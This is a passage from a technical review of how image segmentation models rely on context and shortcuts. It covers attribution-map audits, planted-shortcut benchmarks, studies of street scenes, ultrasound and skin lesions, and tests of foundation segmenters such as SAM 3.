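| Cats and dogs, transformer | 2.5 | 3.3 | 7.4 | 8.3 |

For the birds, the models mostly still found the animal but mislabeled it more often. An outline can therefore look right while the background determines the class. The effect was smaller in the real photographs and sometimes reversed with other training methods. In two of the eight comparisons for cats and dogs, the matched data led to fewer wrong-animal pixels.

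When Achara and colleagues replaced the background with a uniform colour after training, the bird models trained on matched scenes still confused the classes more often than the others did. Training had apparently changed how these models processed the birds themselves, although the artificial background may have contributed to the confusion.

A model that relies on context can also perform differently for different groups of people. Achara and colleagues cite work that traced racial bias in heart segmentation at least partly to differences in the fat under the skin, which lies outside the heart.

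This justifies restricting context that fails the causal test, especially if the model will be used on images with unusual combinations of object and scene. Banning all context would go too far, because it would exclude the kerb as well as the cars.

### An audit procedure

Once people see a bright spot on a map, they can usually think of a reason for it. The criteria are therefore most useful when the auditor applies them before looking at any maps:

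1. **List the evidence.** For each class, write down what is permitted, what is forbidden and what is undecided, with the reason. Specify where the model will run, and how large a change in the mask would count as a failure.
2. **Mark it in the images.** Outline the listed content in a set of test images, including unusual combinations such as sidewalks without cars.
3. **Measure the attribution.** Calculate the share of positive attribution on each kind of content, and compare it with the share of the image that the content covers.
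4. **Change the suspect content.** Remove it or swap it for something realistic, and run the model again with the target region fixed. Change an equally large neutral area as a control. Also add the suspect content to images where the object is absent.
5. **Record how the mask changes.** Count the object's pixels that keep the correct class, switch to another class or become background, as Achara and colleagues do. Check for new false positives elsewhere.

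Marking the content by hand can take a long time. Pahde and colleagues speed it up for image classifiers by finding a direction h in a layer's activations that distinguishes images with an artefact, such as a ruler, from those without it. They then score each new image x as

s = h · a(x)

where a(x) is the list of the layer's activations. People check the highest-scoring images, correct the labels and compute the direction again. An attribution map of s can then outline the artefact. The auditor should check these outlines by eye, because an error in the attribution method could otherwise affect both the outline and the share measured within it.

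Jiang and colleagues require that the swap really changes the content, keeps the image realistic and has an effect that researchers can trace to the edited place. Blurring smooth skin or blacking out an already dark corner fails the first requirement because it changes almost nothing. Jiang and colleagues swap in real patches, though these can still have unnatural edges. Generative models are another option. *RadEdit* (2023), a paper on testing medical models, describes earlier work that used them to edit an object and its background separately.

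The shape of the edited area can also mislead. When Achara and colleagues covered the birds with a uniform colour and left the backgrounds intact, models trained on matched scenes still outlined the foreground with an IoU of roughly 0.80 or more. They conclude that the background alone can reveal where the bird is, but the models may have outlined the bird-shaped fill. Covering a larger area with a different outline would help distinguish these explanations.

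The auditor should record score increases as well as decreases. When Jiang and colleagues tested a U-Net on skin lesions, replacing a patch lowered the Dice score of the chosen region for 14.5% of patches and raised it for 14.8%. A patch that hurts the score in one region may help it in another, so a higher score in one region after replacement does not prove that the model should ignore that patch.

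### Two models with the same context share

Suppose two models segment sidewalks equally well on the test images, and 30% of each model's positive attribution lies outside the sidewalk. The masks exclude kerbs, as in Mapillary Vistas.

| Share of positive attribution | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Sidewalk | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Kerbs | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Parked cars | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Everything else | 0.02 | 0.02 |
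| Total context share | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The total does not show the difference between the models, and it depends on the dataset's conventions. If the masks included kerbs, as in Cityscapes, the context share would fall to 0.04 for model A but only to 0.27 for model B, without any change to either model.

Suppose we replace the cars with empty road. Model A's mean sidewalk probability falls from 0.90 to 0.89, and model B's falls from 0.90 to 0.60. As a control, we replace an equal area of building instead, which lowers both to 0.88. Model B's drop is much larger with the cars replaced than in the control, and if many of its sidewalk pixels also switch to "road", we have good evidence that it relies on the cars.

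Removing the kerb might lower model A's score just as much, but that would not necessarily be a fault, since an annotator could also become unsure without it. Model A may still be unsuitable for a city where poles, not kerbs, separate sidewalks from the road. Its low attribution on cars also does not prove that it ignores them, since cars alone could also be enough for it to predict a sidewalk. Adding cars to a street with neither a kerb nor a sidewalk would test this.

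### What location cannot show

Several cues can occupy the same place on an attribution map. If a bus's colour, shape and texture each produced the same values at the same pixels, even a perfectly faithful map would look the same whichever cue the model used.

*On the Influence of Shape, Texture and Color for Learning Semantic Segmentation* (2024) separated these cues by training models on versions of the images that contained only some of them. Of the reduced combinations, only greyscale images produced models that performed nearly as well as those trained with every cue. Shape often mattered more near the boundaries between classes, while texture helped mostly with classes that cover large areas. These results show what models can learn from each cue, but not which cues a model trained on ordinary images uses. We could test this for the bus by changing its colour while keeping its outline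 and texture.

Overlapping cues also make removal harder. Pahde and colleagues note that an artefact can cover task-relevant tissue, so masking it may remove both. A slight change in colour or brightness from a different scanner affects the whole image, so outlining a forbidden region would be pointless. An auditor can instead test for it by applying one scanner's colours to another's images.

Position can be a cue even in a blank image. Many convolutional networks surround the image with zeros so that their filters can reach the edge. If every pixel in the image is 1, a three-by-three filter that adds up the pixels it covers gives 9 in the interior, 6 along an edge and 4 in a corner. The network therefore has information about position even though the pixels are identical. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021) identifies this zero padding as a key source of position information in such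 networks.

*Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* explains that zero padding lets a network encode the distance to the border within a band around the image. An attribution map cannot show the contribution of the added zeros because they are not pixels of the original image. An auditor can instead test whether the model uses position by cropping the same scan in several ways, so that the organ appears at different distances from the border. If the organ's mask changes even though the surrounding anatomy stays visible, the model is probably using position.

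## Can attribution maps find a shortcut that was planted on purpose?

A real photograph has no correct attribution map to test a method against, as *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out. Researchers can get around this by planting a shortcut. They add a cue to the training images of one class, train a network, and check whether its attribution maps highlight the cue.

The test works only if the network has learned the shortcut. If it hasn't, a map that leaves out the cue is correct. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, checks this by comparing two classifiers for cats and automobiles. One was trained on ordinary images, and the other on images in which every automobile had a small white square in the top-left corner. The first was right on 86.5% of ordinary test images and 83.5% of those with the square. The second was right on 63.0% of the ordinary images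 and 98.0% of those with the square, so it relied on the square.

### Digits on textured backgrounds

In 2019, Hoyer and colleagues built a benchmark of this kind for segmentation to test grid saliency. Their method searches for the least context that preserves a prediction. Each greyscale image is 64 by 64 pixels and shows a handwritten digit filled with a texture. The background has one texture in its upper half and another in its lower half. The network labels each pixel as one of the ten digits or as background.

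In the unbiased version, any of 25 textures can appear with any digit. In the biased versions, one digit always comes with the same background texture, which is in the upper half of some images and the lower half of others. With a strong bias, that texture never appears behind any other digit. With a weak bias, it also appears behind the others, so it is a less reliable clue. Hoyer and colleagues combined each of the ten digits with five textures, which gave 50 datasets for each bias strength.

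To check that the networks had learned the shortcut, the researchers tested them on unbiased images. The IoU for the biased digit fell clearly, and fell further when the bias was strong. It also fell for some similar-looking digits. For example, tying a texture to nine made the networks worse at segmenting fours, probably because a four on that texture resembled a nine.

The benchmark gives each map two scores:

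detection = Σ_(i in C) M_i / |C|

localisation = Σ_(i in B) M_i / Σ_(i in C) M_i

M_i is the map's value at pixel i, C is the digit's context, and B is the part of the context in the half with the planted texture. Suppose the context has 3,500 pixels and their values add up to 700, of which 630 is in the biased half. The detection score is 700/3,500 = 0.2. A good method should give a much higher detection score for the biased digit than for the others. The localisation score is 630/700 = 0.9, compared with about 0.5 if the values were spread evenly over the context.

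| Method | Detection | Localisation |
|---|---|---|
| Grid saliency | High for the biased digit, low for the others | Above 0.9 |
| Integrated Gradients | High for the biased digit, but also high for the others | About 0.5 |
| Plain gradient and SmoothGrad | Unreliable, varies with the texture | About 0.5 |

Grid saliency did well with both strengths of bias and with three different encoders. It also needed only biased images to detect the shortcut, which is useful because unbiased ones are often impossible to collect. Integrated Gradients raised false alarms, so a user would have to choose a threshold for suspicious values, which is especially hard when the bias is weak. However, Hoyer and colleagues used a version that leaves out the multiplication by the distance from the baseline, so the standard version might behave differently.

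Grid saliency did not explain why the networks got worse at fours, because it finds only context that supports a prediction. The texture tied to nine counted against four.

### How far the digit result reaches

The benchmark's layout suits grid saliency. The method's mask was a 4 by 4 grid of cells, each 16 by 16 pixels. The boundary between the two background textures fell exactly between two rows of cells, so the search could restore one half without touching the other. A cue the size of the textbook's white square would have filled only a small part of one cell. But resolution does not explain why the gradient methods did worse, because Hoyer and colleagues averaged those maps over cells of the same size.

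The scoring also favours a method that looks for sufficient context. The planted texture may be enough to preserve the prediction, so the search may not need to restore the other half. Gradients measure how small changes to the input affect the network's score. Since the texture could be in either half, the network had to examine both, and a small change in the half without the texture may have affected the score. Some of the gradient methods' attribution there could therefore be faithful, even though the benchmark counts it as an error.

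The benchmark is also limited to toy images with one shortcut at a time, and it compares only four methods, none from the Grad-CAM family. Every shortcut occupies a large, visible area, so the benchmark doesn't test whether attribution maps can find a slight colour shift or the zero padding at an image's border.

Hasany and colleagues' artificial images also test segmentation with a known rule, although the rule is not a shortcut. Each image contains several pieces of clothing, three of which form a triangle. A U-Net has to segment those three and treat the rest as background, so an object's label depends on where the others are. MiSuRe and RISE marked mostly the same areas as important, while Seg-Grad-CAM's maps were very different. Keeping only MiSuRe's region preserved the prediction with a Dice of 0.965, compared with 0.665 for the better of two Seg-Grad-CAM settings, which kept far more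 of the image. But each map explained all three objects together, so the experiment did not test whether a map for one object would show that its label depends on the other two.

*Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) also planted a cue in real photographs, but for object detection. It introduced D-RISE, a version of RISE for detectors, and tested it by putting a coloured dot at a top corner of the box around every fire hydrant and stop sign in the training images. On images without dots, the resulting detector's average precision was 11% lower for hydrants and 13% lower for stop signs than with normal training, while other classes were unaffected. When the researchers moved the dot away from a hydrant, the detector sometimes detected a hydrant in the empty background, and the D-RISE map highlighted the dot.

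The researchers already knew about the dot. But they also averaged the maps of all detected hydrants, and the average had a conspicuous bright spot at the corner that someone who didn't know about the dot might have noticed.

### Known and unknown shortcuts in classifiers

Adebayo and colleagues' 2022 study of image classifiers mainly concerns the user's prior knowledge. They planted blurred backgrounds, which none of the four attribution methods reliably revealed, and two visible cues: a hospital tag and a pattern of stripes. They compared classifiers that relied on a cue with sound ones, which switched to the cue's class less than 10% of the time when the cue was added.

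For the tag, they measured how similar the maps were, on a scale where 1 means identical and values above 0.75 mean high visual similarity. The ranges cover the four methods:

| Maps compared | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model on tagged images, and an ideal map of the tag | 0.65–0.81 | 0.47–0.76 | 0.71–0.88 |
| Sound model on tagged images, and an ideal map of the tag | 0.46–0.61 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.73–0.81 |
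| Shortcut model and sound model, both on untagged images | 0.35–0.75 | 0.32–0.66 | 0.39–0.64 |

The first row shows that someone who suspects the tag can examine tagged images and see it highlighted. This is weak evidence that the model relies on the tag, because the second row shows that the maps also highlighted the tag when the model ignored it. For dogs, the sound model's plain gradient maps resembled the ideal tag map more closely (0.76) than the shortcut model's did (0.71).

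The third row represents a user who doesn't know about the tag and has only ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal the shortcut in this situation. The conclusion is reasonable, but the numbers alone don't establish it. For every method except Guided Backpropagation, the two models' maps looked quite different, with a similarity of at most 0.42. But a user normally has only one model, and a difference between maps does not identify its cause. The similarity measure is also hard to interpret. In a toy example in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, maps of pure noise had a similarity of 0.996.

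More direct evidence comes from a user study in which Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how willing they were to recommend a dog classifier. For the shortcut models, the median was 4 with no explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not participants had heard about possible shortcuts. The maps made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the models. The median fell to 2 only for people who knew about possible shortcuts and saw results from TCAV, a method that measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user has named.

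Software can detect differences in attribution maps that people miss. For each of three planted cues, *Explainer Divergence Scores* trained 100 classifiers that relied on the cue and 100 that did not. It then trained another classifier to distinguish the two groups using their Integrated Gradients maps. On networks not used in its training, this second classifier was right 72 to 83% of the time for simple flat shapes and at least 98% of the time for rendered 3D scenes, where guessing would give 50%. In the 3D scenes, it was equally accurate on images that contained neither the cue nor the class tied to it.

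This does not quite solve the problem of unknown shortcuts. The judge learned from networks with the same planted cue as those it later examined, so the result doesn't show that it would recognise a different cue. An auditor with a single finished model would also have to train many others for comparison.

A planted shortcut is also harder to find when the image being examined lacks the cue. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a classifier learned to recognise sheep by a red patch and then mistook sheep without the patch for cows. Grad-CAM could not highlight the missing patch. A method that traces predictions back to the training data found it by identifying the most influential training image and the pixels in it that mattered. *Introduction to Computer Vision*, however, describes Grad-CAM as a useful detector even when the white square is absent. That square was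 always in the same corner, so the network could have learned to respond to the location.

### Comparing the rankings of three classifiers

Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, look for shortcuts across a whole dataset instead of in individual maps. Their method, OSCAR, tests whether a classifier relies on features linked to a named attribute, such as a person's sex. It works as follows:

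1. Train a baseline model for the same task on data in which the attribute does not predict the label. Train another model to predict the attribute itself.
2. Make attribution maps for the test images with these two models and the model under investigation. Divide every map into the same regions and rank them by their mean attribution.
3. Take the median rank of each region over all images, which gives one ranking per model.
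4. Correlate the investigated model's ranking with the attribute model's, after removing what the baseline's ranking can predict.

The last step is a partial correlation:

ρ = corr(e_T, e_A), with e_T = R_T − (a + b·R_B) and e_A = R_A − (c + d·R_B)

R_T, R_A and R_B are the rankings of the investigated model, the attribute model and the baseline, and the constants a to d come from regression. Suppose the chin ranks 50th for a baseline that recognises blond hair, 10th for the investigated model and 5th for an attribute model that predicts gender. The investigated model then ranks the chin higher than the task seems to require, as the gender model does. If this happens for many regions, ρ is high.

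Achara and colleagues planted the shortcut by choosing training images in which hair colour was closely tied to gender. Of 10,000 photographs of faces, 9,950 showed either a blond woman or a man with another hair colour. Two classifiers trained on these photographs were right for only 21% and 17% of images in the combination of hair colour and gender on which each did worst, far below the balanced baselines. The researchers used the same method to link sex with fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays and with Alzheimer's disease in brain scans.

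The partial correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.97. Adding more images that broke the pattern moved the correlation towards zero for the X-rays and made it negative for the faces. OSCAR therefore responded to the strength of the planted association. Testing whether a network's features contain information about gender did not separate the models, because the balanced baseline's features contained almost as much.

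Achara and colleagues also used the results to weaken the suspicious regions and strengthen the task-related ones inside the network. For one face classifier, this raised the worst group's accuracy from 21% to 75%, while applying the same adjustments at random locations left it at about 21%. This is evidence that OSCAR found the right locations. The other face classifier improved less, from 17% to 38%. On the X-rays, one model improved by about four points and the other got slightly worse.

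The statistical significance is probably overstated, because the permutation test shuffles regions of the map as if they were independent. On a 224-pixel image, the Grad-CAM map from the last layer of ResNet50, one of the networks used, has only 7 by 7 cells. Enlarging the map and dividing it into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels produces 196 regions, but neighbouring regions get their values from the same few cells.

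OSCAR also requires someone to name the attribute and label the images with it, so it tests for shortcuts that someone already suspects. With those labels, a user could find the problem without OSCAR by comparing accuracy between groups, but OSCAR also estimates where the relevant features are. It needs roughly aligned images, so it suits faces and registered brain scans better than street scenes.

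### Recent tests and the gap in segmentation

Other recent work on classifiers relaxes some of these requirements. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) summarises attribution by image segment, which helps with cues that change position. It found planted shortcuts that occurred in only a small fraction of images and hardly affected accuracy. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) needs no labels for the suspected attribute. It examines concepts rather than attribution maps, splitting a trained network's activations into concepts and using gradients to find those that may be spurious. Suppressing those concepts substantially improved accuracy for the worst-served groups on two of its three benchmarks.

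The planted datasets have also become more varied. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (November 2026) places pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and uses a coloured patch, the type of background or a tint over the whole image as the shortcut. The shortcut matches the class in 50, 80 or 95% of images, compared with 10% by chance. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) adds watermarks to every training image of the digit six. One test set keeps this pattern, and another watermarks 20% of images regardless of the digit.

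There does not seem to be a comparable test of attribution maps for segmentation from 2025 or 2026. Sakib and colleagues' benchmark has no planted shortcut. *Right Regions, Wrong Labels* planted an association between birds and backgrounds, but it counted errors in the predicted masks. The main evidence that a map can locate a planted shortcut in segmentation therefore still comes from the 2019 digits experiment.

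The bird images would be a good basis for a new test. Researchers could train one network on matched scenes and another on unrelated ones, then swap the backgrounds to confirm that only the first relies on them. They could then compare gradient, Grad-CAM and perturbation maps from both networks, and repeat the experiment with a small marker and with a tint. To test whether the maps reveal unknown shortcuts, they would also have to show them to people who don't know what was planted. The tint has no single correct location, so its test could only measure whether people or software can tell the two networks' maps apart.

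## What do trained segmentation models rely on?

Planted shortcuts test whether an attribution method can find a known cue. Ordinary training images also contain unplanted cues, which researchers have looked for in street scenes, photographs and medical scans. Most of these studies used either attribution maps or interventions such as erasing an object, but not both, so the two kinds of evidence usually concern different models.

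### Sidewalks without cars

The link between sidewalks and parked cars is a real finding. Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, erased one object at a time from photographs and measured how the segmentation of the rest of the image changed. Their model was UperNet, a convolutional network that labels 140 classes in the indoor and outdoor scenes of ADE20K. The annotated masks told them which pixels to erase, and an inpainting network filled the holes. For each pair of classes they calculated

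AR(i, j) = (images where erasing j changes the IoU of i by at least α) / (images that contain both i and j)

where α is a fixed threshold. Erasing cars changed the IoU of the road in 21% of images and that of the sidewalk in 22%. The measure counts improvements as well as losses, so it doesn't show how often the masks got worse. In one example, UperNet marked a sidewalk that wasn't there once the car was gone.

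The inpainting could have caused some of these changes. Shetty and colleagues argue against this because most pairs of classes hardly affected each other, whereas artefacts should have disturbed every class. This makes a general disturbance unlikely, but the patch that replaces a car almost always touches the road, so flaws in it could affect roads and sidewalks more than other classes. Inpainting an equally large patch of empty road would have tested this.

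In the study, erasing a plant affected the segmentation of its pot in 50% of images, often because the network relabelled the pot as a trash can. The researchers consider this dependence reasonable, since an empty pot looks like a trash can.

They also compared unedited photographs with and without cars, and trained a second UperNet partly on edited images:

| IoU on unedited photographs | With cars (258 images) | Without cars (149 images) |
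|---|---|---|
| Road, ordinary training | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Road, trained with edited images | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Sidewalk, ordinary training | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Sidewalk, trained with edited images | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The fall from 0.67 to 0.40 fits the idea that the network needs cars to find sidewalks, but scene type confounds the comparison. A photograph without cars may show a park path or a country lane, where the sidewalk is narrower or harder to recognise.

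The effect of the training is easier to interpret. Scene type can't explain the rise from 0.40 to 0.46, because both networks were tested on the same 149 photographs without cars. The second network still scored 0.19 lower on sidewalks without cars than on those with cars, which could be due to the scenes, a remaining dependence on cars, or both.

After this training, erasing any single class affected the road in at most 9% of images and the sidewalk in at most 14%. Erasing cars had previously affected them in 21% and 22% of images, respectively. Some of the improvement may come from familiarity with inpainted images, since the test used the same kind of edit as the training.

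The choice of objects to erase mattered. Erasing random ones reduced the mean IoU over all classes from 0.377 to 0.320, because many were too large to inpaint well. The best version reached 0.385. It mostly erased objects from classes that the network already segmented easily, and penalised the network for still predicting the erased class in the filled area. In a smaller experiment with only cars, roads and sidewalks, however, training on edited images lowered the overall score from 0.774 to 0.742.

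All this evidence comes from interventions. Shetty and colleagues did not compute attribution maps, so we don't know whether a map of the sidewalk score would have highlighted the cars.

### Riders and their bicycles

Hoyer and colleagues applied grid saliency to DeepLabv3+ on 500 Cityscapes street scenes. They grouped the attribution in each segment's context by the annotated class of the pixels it fell on, summed it over all images, and converted the totals into shares.

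| Correct class | Network's label | Bicycle | Building | Road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rider | Rider | 22% | 11% | 17% |
| Rider | Person | 10% | 24% | 13% |
| Person | Person | 3% | 22% | 12% |
| Person | Rider | 18% | 13% | 9% |

Hoyer and colleagues also measured which classes occupied a band around each segment, because a share of 22% would mean little if bicycles made up 22% of riders' surroundings anyway. Compared with this band, the maps for riders gave more weight to bicycles and less to roads, vegetation and buildings. This is reasonable evidence that bicycles supported the label "rider", which is a proper use of context.

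The drop from 22% to 10% is harder to interpret. Each map explains the label that the network gave, so when the network mistakes a rider for a pedestrian, the map explains the person score. Grid saliency restores only context that supports that score, and a bicycle probably lowers it. The bicycle could therefore get little attribution even if it strongly influenced the network, so the drop doesn't show that the network overlooked the bicycle.

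Distance from the bicycle may also matter. In one photograph, the network labelled a rider's legs correctly but labelled the upper body, which was farther from the bicycle, as a person. Explaining the rider score at the mislabelled pixels would help to distinguish between these possibilities.

The layout of the scene can produce similar patterns. When the network mistook a pole for a building, 57% of the context attribution lay on buildings, compared with 23% for correctly labelled poles. The buildings may have caused the mistakes, but poles in front of buildings are also the most likely to be mistaken for buildings, and buildings fill most of the context around those poles.

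Hoyer and colleagues also describe a pedestrian with a stroller whose head, shoulders and arms the network labelled as rider. The map for these parts highlighted the arms and the stroller's handles, while the map for the correctly labelled parts did not. They suggest that the pose of the arms, and perhaps the handles' resemblance to those of a bicycle, caused the error.

Grid saliency starts from an object on a plain background, so these maps don't show what the network would do in a realistic street without the bicycle or the stroller. Removing those objects by inpainting and running the network again would show whether the labels change.

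### Marks on ultrasound images

During a fetal ultrasound examination, the operator freezes the image and adds text and calipers. Clinical archives are full of these marked images, but a tool that outlines organs during live scanning has to work before the marks are added.

*Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* studied this with 3,775 images from the third trimester, in which a network segmented 13 anatomical structures. The researchers tested the network on the original images and on copies from which they had removed the marks by inpainting. They also used 110 recordings of real examinations. In each recording they compared the network's mask for the frozen picture before the operator added marks with its mask afterwards. Finally, they trained another network on images without marks and repeated the comparison:

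| View | Dice, marked images | Dice, marks removed | Before and after marks, ordinary network | Before and after marks, trained without marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 76.97 | 70.85 | 89.07 | 98.39 |
| Abdomen | 82.06 | 78.85 | 94.75 | 98.53 |
| Femur | 93.82 | 91.84 | 91.51 | 95.38 |
| Cervix | 76.29 | 71.81 | 82.42 | 97.00 |

All values are Dice scores in percent. The first two columns compare the network's masks with a doctor's, and the last two compare the network's masks with each other.

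Removing the marks lowered accuracy in every view, by 2 to 6 points. A reaction to the inpainting may explain part of the drop, but not all of it, because in the recordings the marks were real and the ultrasound picture underneath stayed the same. A network that ignored the marks would have scored close to 100 there, apart from small effects where a mark covered tissue.

The network trained without marks came much closer to that. Its scores show that it was more consistent, but not whether it was more accurate. *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* notes that removing calipers was not standard practice in fetal ultrasound segmentation. *Improved cystic hygroma detection from prenatal imaging using ultrasound-specific self-supervised representation learning* (2025), a later study on detecting a fetal abnormality, removed calipers, text and icons by inpainting before training.

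The segmentation experiments did not use attribution maps. The researchers removed text and calipers together, so they could not tell which of them the network used. A faithful map could have helped show this.

### Lesions near the edge of the image

The same work describes a shortcut that comes from a network's architecture and its training images together. Photographers usually place a skin lesion near the centre of the picture, and convolutional networks usually pad the image with zeros. The proposed mechanism has four steps:

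1. An output pixel whose receptive field extends past the border receives some of these zeros, which give it distinctive features.
2. In the training images, these pixels are almost always background, because the lesions are in the middle.
3. Training rewards the network for turning the distinctive features into the label "background".
4. When a new image has a lesion near the border, the network labels it as background even though it looks like a lesion.

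The band of pixels affected by padding can be wide. A receptive field of 143 pixels extends 71 pixels in each direction from its center. In an image of 256 by 256 pixels, only the central 114 by 114 would be unaffected, so about 80% of the pixels would have some padding zeros in their receptive fields. Most of these would have few, and the outer parts of a receptive field usually contribute little to the output.

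To test for the shortcut, the researchers cut each image of a public skin lesion dataset into quarters and kept one at random, so that a lesion from the centre appeared in a corner. They trained one U-Net on the original images and another on the quarters, and tested both on quarters. The Dice score of the U-Net trained on original images fell with distance from the centre, and it labelled almost no pixels at the edge as lesion. The U-Net trained on quarters did about equally well everywhere.

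This intervention shows that the first U-Net depended on position, but it is weaker evidence that the zero padding was the cause. The first U-Net was also trained on few lesions cut off by the border, so it might have failed on them with any padding. Retraining it with different padding would have separated the two explanations. The researchers mention reflecting or repeating the image's edge as alternatives to zeros, but they expect these to weaken the shortcut without removing it, because the network could still detect the border.

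They prefer random cropping during training, so that the image border no longer predicts the label "background". Cropping adds little computation, but they cite a survey in which fewer than 15% of papers on skin lesion segmentation since 2014 had used it.

*Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* left open whether vision transformers have the same problem. They add a positional encoding, which tells the network where each patch is, rather than padding the image in this way. In *What DINO saw*, Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) found that this encoding can bias the features of transformers such as the DINO models by position, which leads to poor segmentations of unfamiliar kinds of images. When they replaced the encoding with one based on the distances between patches and fine-tuned the models to reproduce their original features, the features became more uniform and the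 segmentations improved. Position can therefore affect a transformer's segmentations too, but this does not show that transformers miss lesions near the border.

### How far a vessel model looks

A doctor tracing a blood vessel uses its connections to other vessels as well as its local appearance. *Do Segmentation Models Understand Vascular Structure?*, from April 2025, used plain gradient maps to examine whether segmentation networks do the same. The researchers trained 3D U-Nets on CT scans of the liver and MRI scans of brain arteries. They then computed a map for each of a set of output voxels at anatomical landmarks: branching points, vessel endings and the midpoints between them. They included only voxels that the networks had correctly labelled as vessel.

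| | Liver CT | Brain MR |
|---|---|---|
| Maps | 2,612 | 8,529 |
| Maps with a compact bright region near the voxel | 99.7% | 94.6% |
| Median distance from the voxel to the region's centre | 0.64 voxels | 0.20 voxels |
| Average attribution inside the region, relative to outside | 109 times | 356 times |

Attribution strength was only weakly related to the vessel's thickness, tubular shape or the number of vessels connected to it. The researchers conclude that the networks relied mostly on local appearance and made little use of the wider vascular structure.

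The maps support the first part of this conclusion better than the second. The distances are measured from the voxel to the centre of the bright region, so they don't show how wide the region was. Both the regions and the vessels were larger in the liver scans than in the brain scans, so the networks may have used an area suited to the size of the typical vessel.

The ratios of 109 and 356 compare averages per voxel, but there are far more voxels outside the bright region than inside it. If the region filled one thousandth of the block being analysed, the rest of the block in the liver scans would still hold about nine times as much attribution in total (999/109 ≈ 9.2). Much of that could be noise, which is common in plain gradient maps, or weak evidence from distant vessels.

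A weak correlation with connectivity doesn't show that the network ignored connections. It could use them without producing larger gradients where more vessels meet. The maps alone can't show whether it does, so researchers would need to alter the image. They could erase a distant stretch of vessel and check whether the label at the chosen voxel changes. They could also hide everything beyond a certain distance and restore it gradually, as Spagnolo and colleagues did for brain lesions.

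### The right outline with the wrong label

In their April 2026 study of birds and pets, Achara and colleagues use the term "label flips" for pixels that a model assigns to the wrong animal rather than to the background. IoU can be the same for both errors. If a model labels 30 of a landbird's 100 pixels as waterbird and the other 70 correctly, the IoU for landbird is 0.70, just as it would be if the model had labelled those 30 pixels as background. The first error suggests that the model confused the classes, while the second suggests that it failed to find part of the bird.

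The intervention changed the training data. The training set with matched scenes had 1,167 bird images of each common combination, such as a landbird on land, and 62 of each rare one. The balanced set had 615 of each combination. The test images stayed the same, so the rise in flips from 5.7% to 12.6% with the convolutional encoder came from the training images or from chance differences between training runs. Chance is an unlikely explanation because the other models trained on birds showed the same pattern.

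Two standard remedies helped little. One gave more weight to the combinations with the highest loss, and the other mixed up the backgrounds during training. Both reduced the flip rate only from 12.6% to 11.7%. With the transformer encoder, one left the rate at 10.0% and the other raised it to 11.5%.

Achara and colleagues examined the networks' internal features rather than attribution maps. They averaged the features over the animal's pixels and found that a simple classifier could predict the scene from them. In networks trained on matched scenes, the classifier needed only a few combinations of features. This shows that the features inside the animal's outline contained information about the background, but not that the networks used it. It also illustrates how a Grad-CAM map from a deep layer could highlight a bird because of the water around it.

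The study also proposes a score that flags likely flips without annotated masks. For each pixel labelled as an animal, it considers only the probabilities p₁ and p₂ of the two animals:

r = −q₁ log q₁ − q₂ log q₂, with q_k = p_k / (p₁ + p₂)

If the model gives landbird 0.5 and waterbird 0.4, r is about 0.69, close to the maximum. If it gives them 0.85 and 0.05, r is about 0.21. The score for the image is the average of r over the predicted animal.

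Flips were concentrated in the 10% of images with the highest scores. But with matched scenes, they also appeared at lower scores, so the warning became less reliable when the shortcut was stronger. A model that is confident in the wrong animal would not trigger the warning.

### Current foundation segmenters

Newer models segment whatever a user describes in words. SAM 3, a successor to the Segment Anything Model, takes a short phrase and either outlines the matching objects or reports that there are none. This allows a new kind of test, in which the user asks for something that the surroundings suggest but the image doesn't contain.

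Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Concepts*, built 2,146 such tests by editing photographs with an image generator. They changed an object's surface pattern, its surroundings or its material, and kept its position and outline. For example, they placed a teddy bear in the snow and asked for a "polar bear". SAM 3 outlined the teddy bear with high confidence. These are the percentages of misleading prompts that each system accepted:

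| System | Changed pattern | Changed surroundings | Changed material |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 | 10.3 | 7.9 | 66.3 |
| OpenSeeD | 1.1 | 4.7 | 63.3 |
| OWLv2 with SAM | 7.0 | 25.5 | 62.7 |
| YOLO-World | 18.7 | 70.5 | 89.6 |
| Grounded SAM 2 | 90.5 | 98.1 | 99.3 |
| SAM 3 with GPT-5.5 checking the result | 8.1 | 12.0 | 29.2 |

SAM 3 rejected 92% of the prompts that only the surroundings supported, so the teddy bear was an exception. It did much worse when the material changed, such as when an airplane was made of cloud and the prompt asked for a "real airplane". Having GPT-5.5 check the result more than halved the errors caused by material but slightly increased those caused by surroundings. OpenSeeD accepted fewer misleading prompts than SAM 3 when the pattern or surroundings changed, but its lower overall scores on these images imply that it also rejected more correct prompts.

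Grounded SAM 2 accepted nearly every misleading prompt of every kind, so its 98.1% is weak evidence that it relies on context. To measure the effect of the snow, one would also need to know how often a system accepts "polar bear" for the same teddy bear in its original surroundings. The objects remained clearly visible, so SAM 3's low rate is little evidence of how much it uses context for small or ambiguous objects.

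The opposite intervention replaces the object and keeps the surroundings. Li, Juvekar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Counterfactual Segmentation Reasoning* to test models that combine segmentation with a language model. In one example, they replaced a blue bus with a yellow taxi. They asked the models to segment the taxi in the original photograph and the bus in the edited one, so the correct answer was no mask both times. Their score is 0 if the model draws nothing and 1 if it exactly outlines the wrong vehicle.

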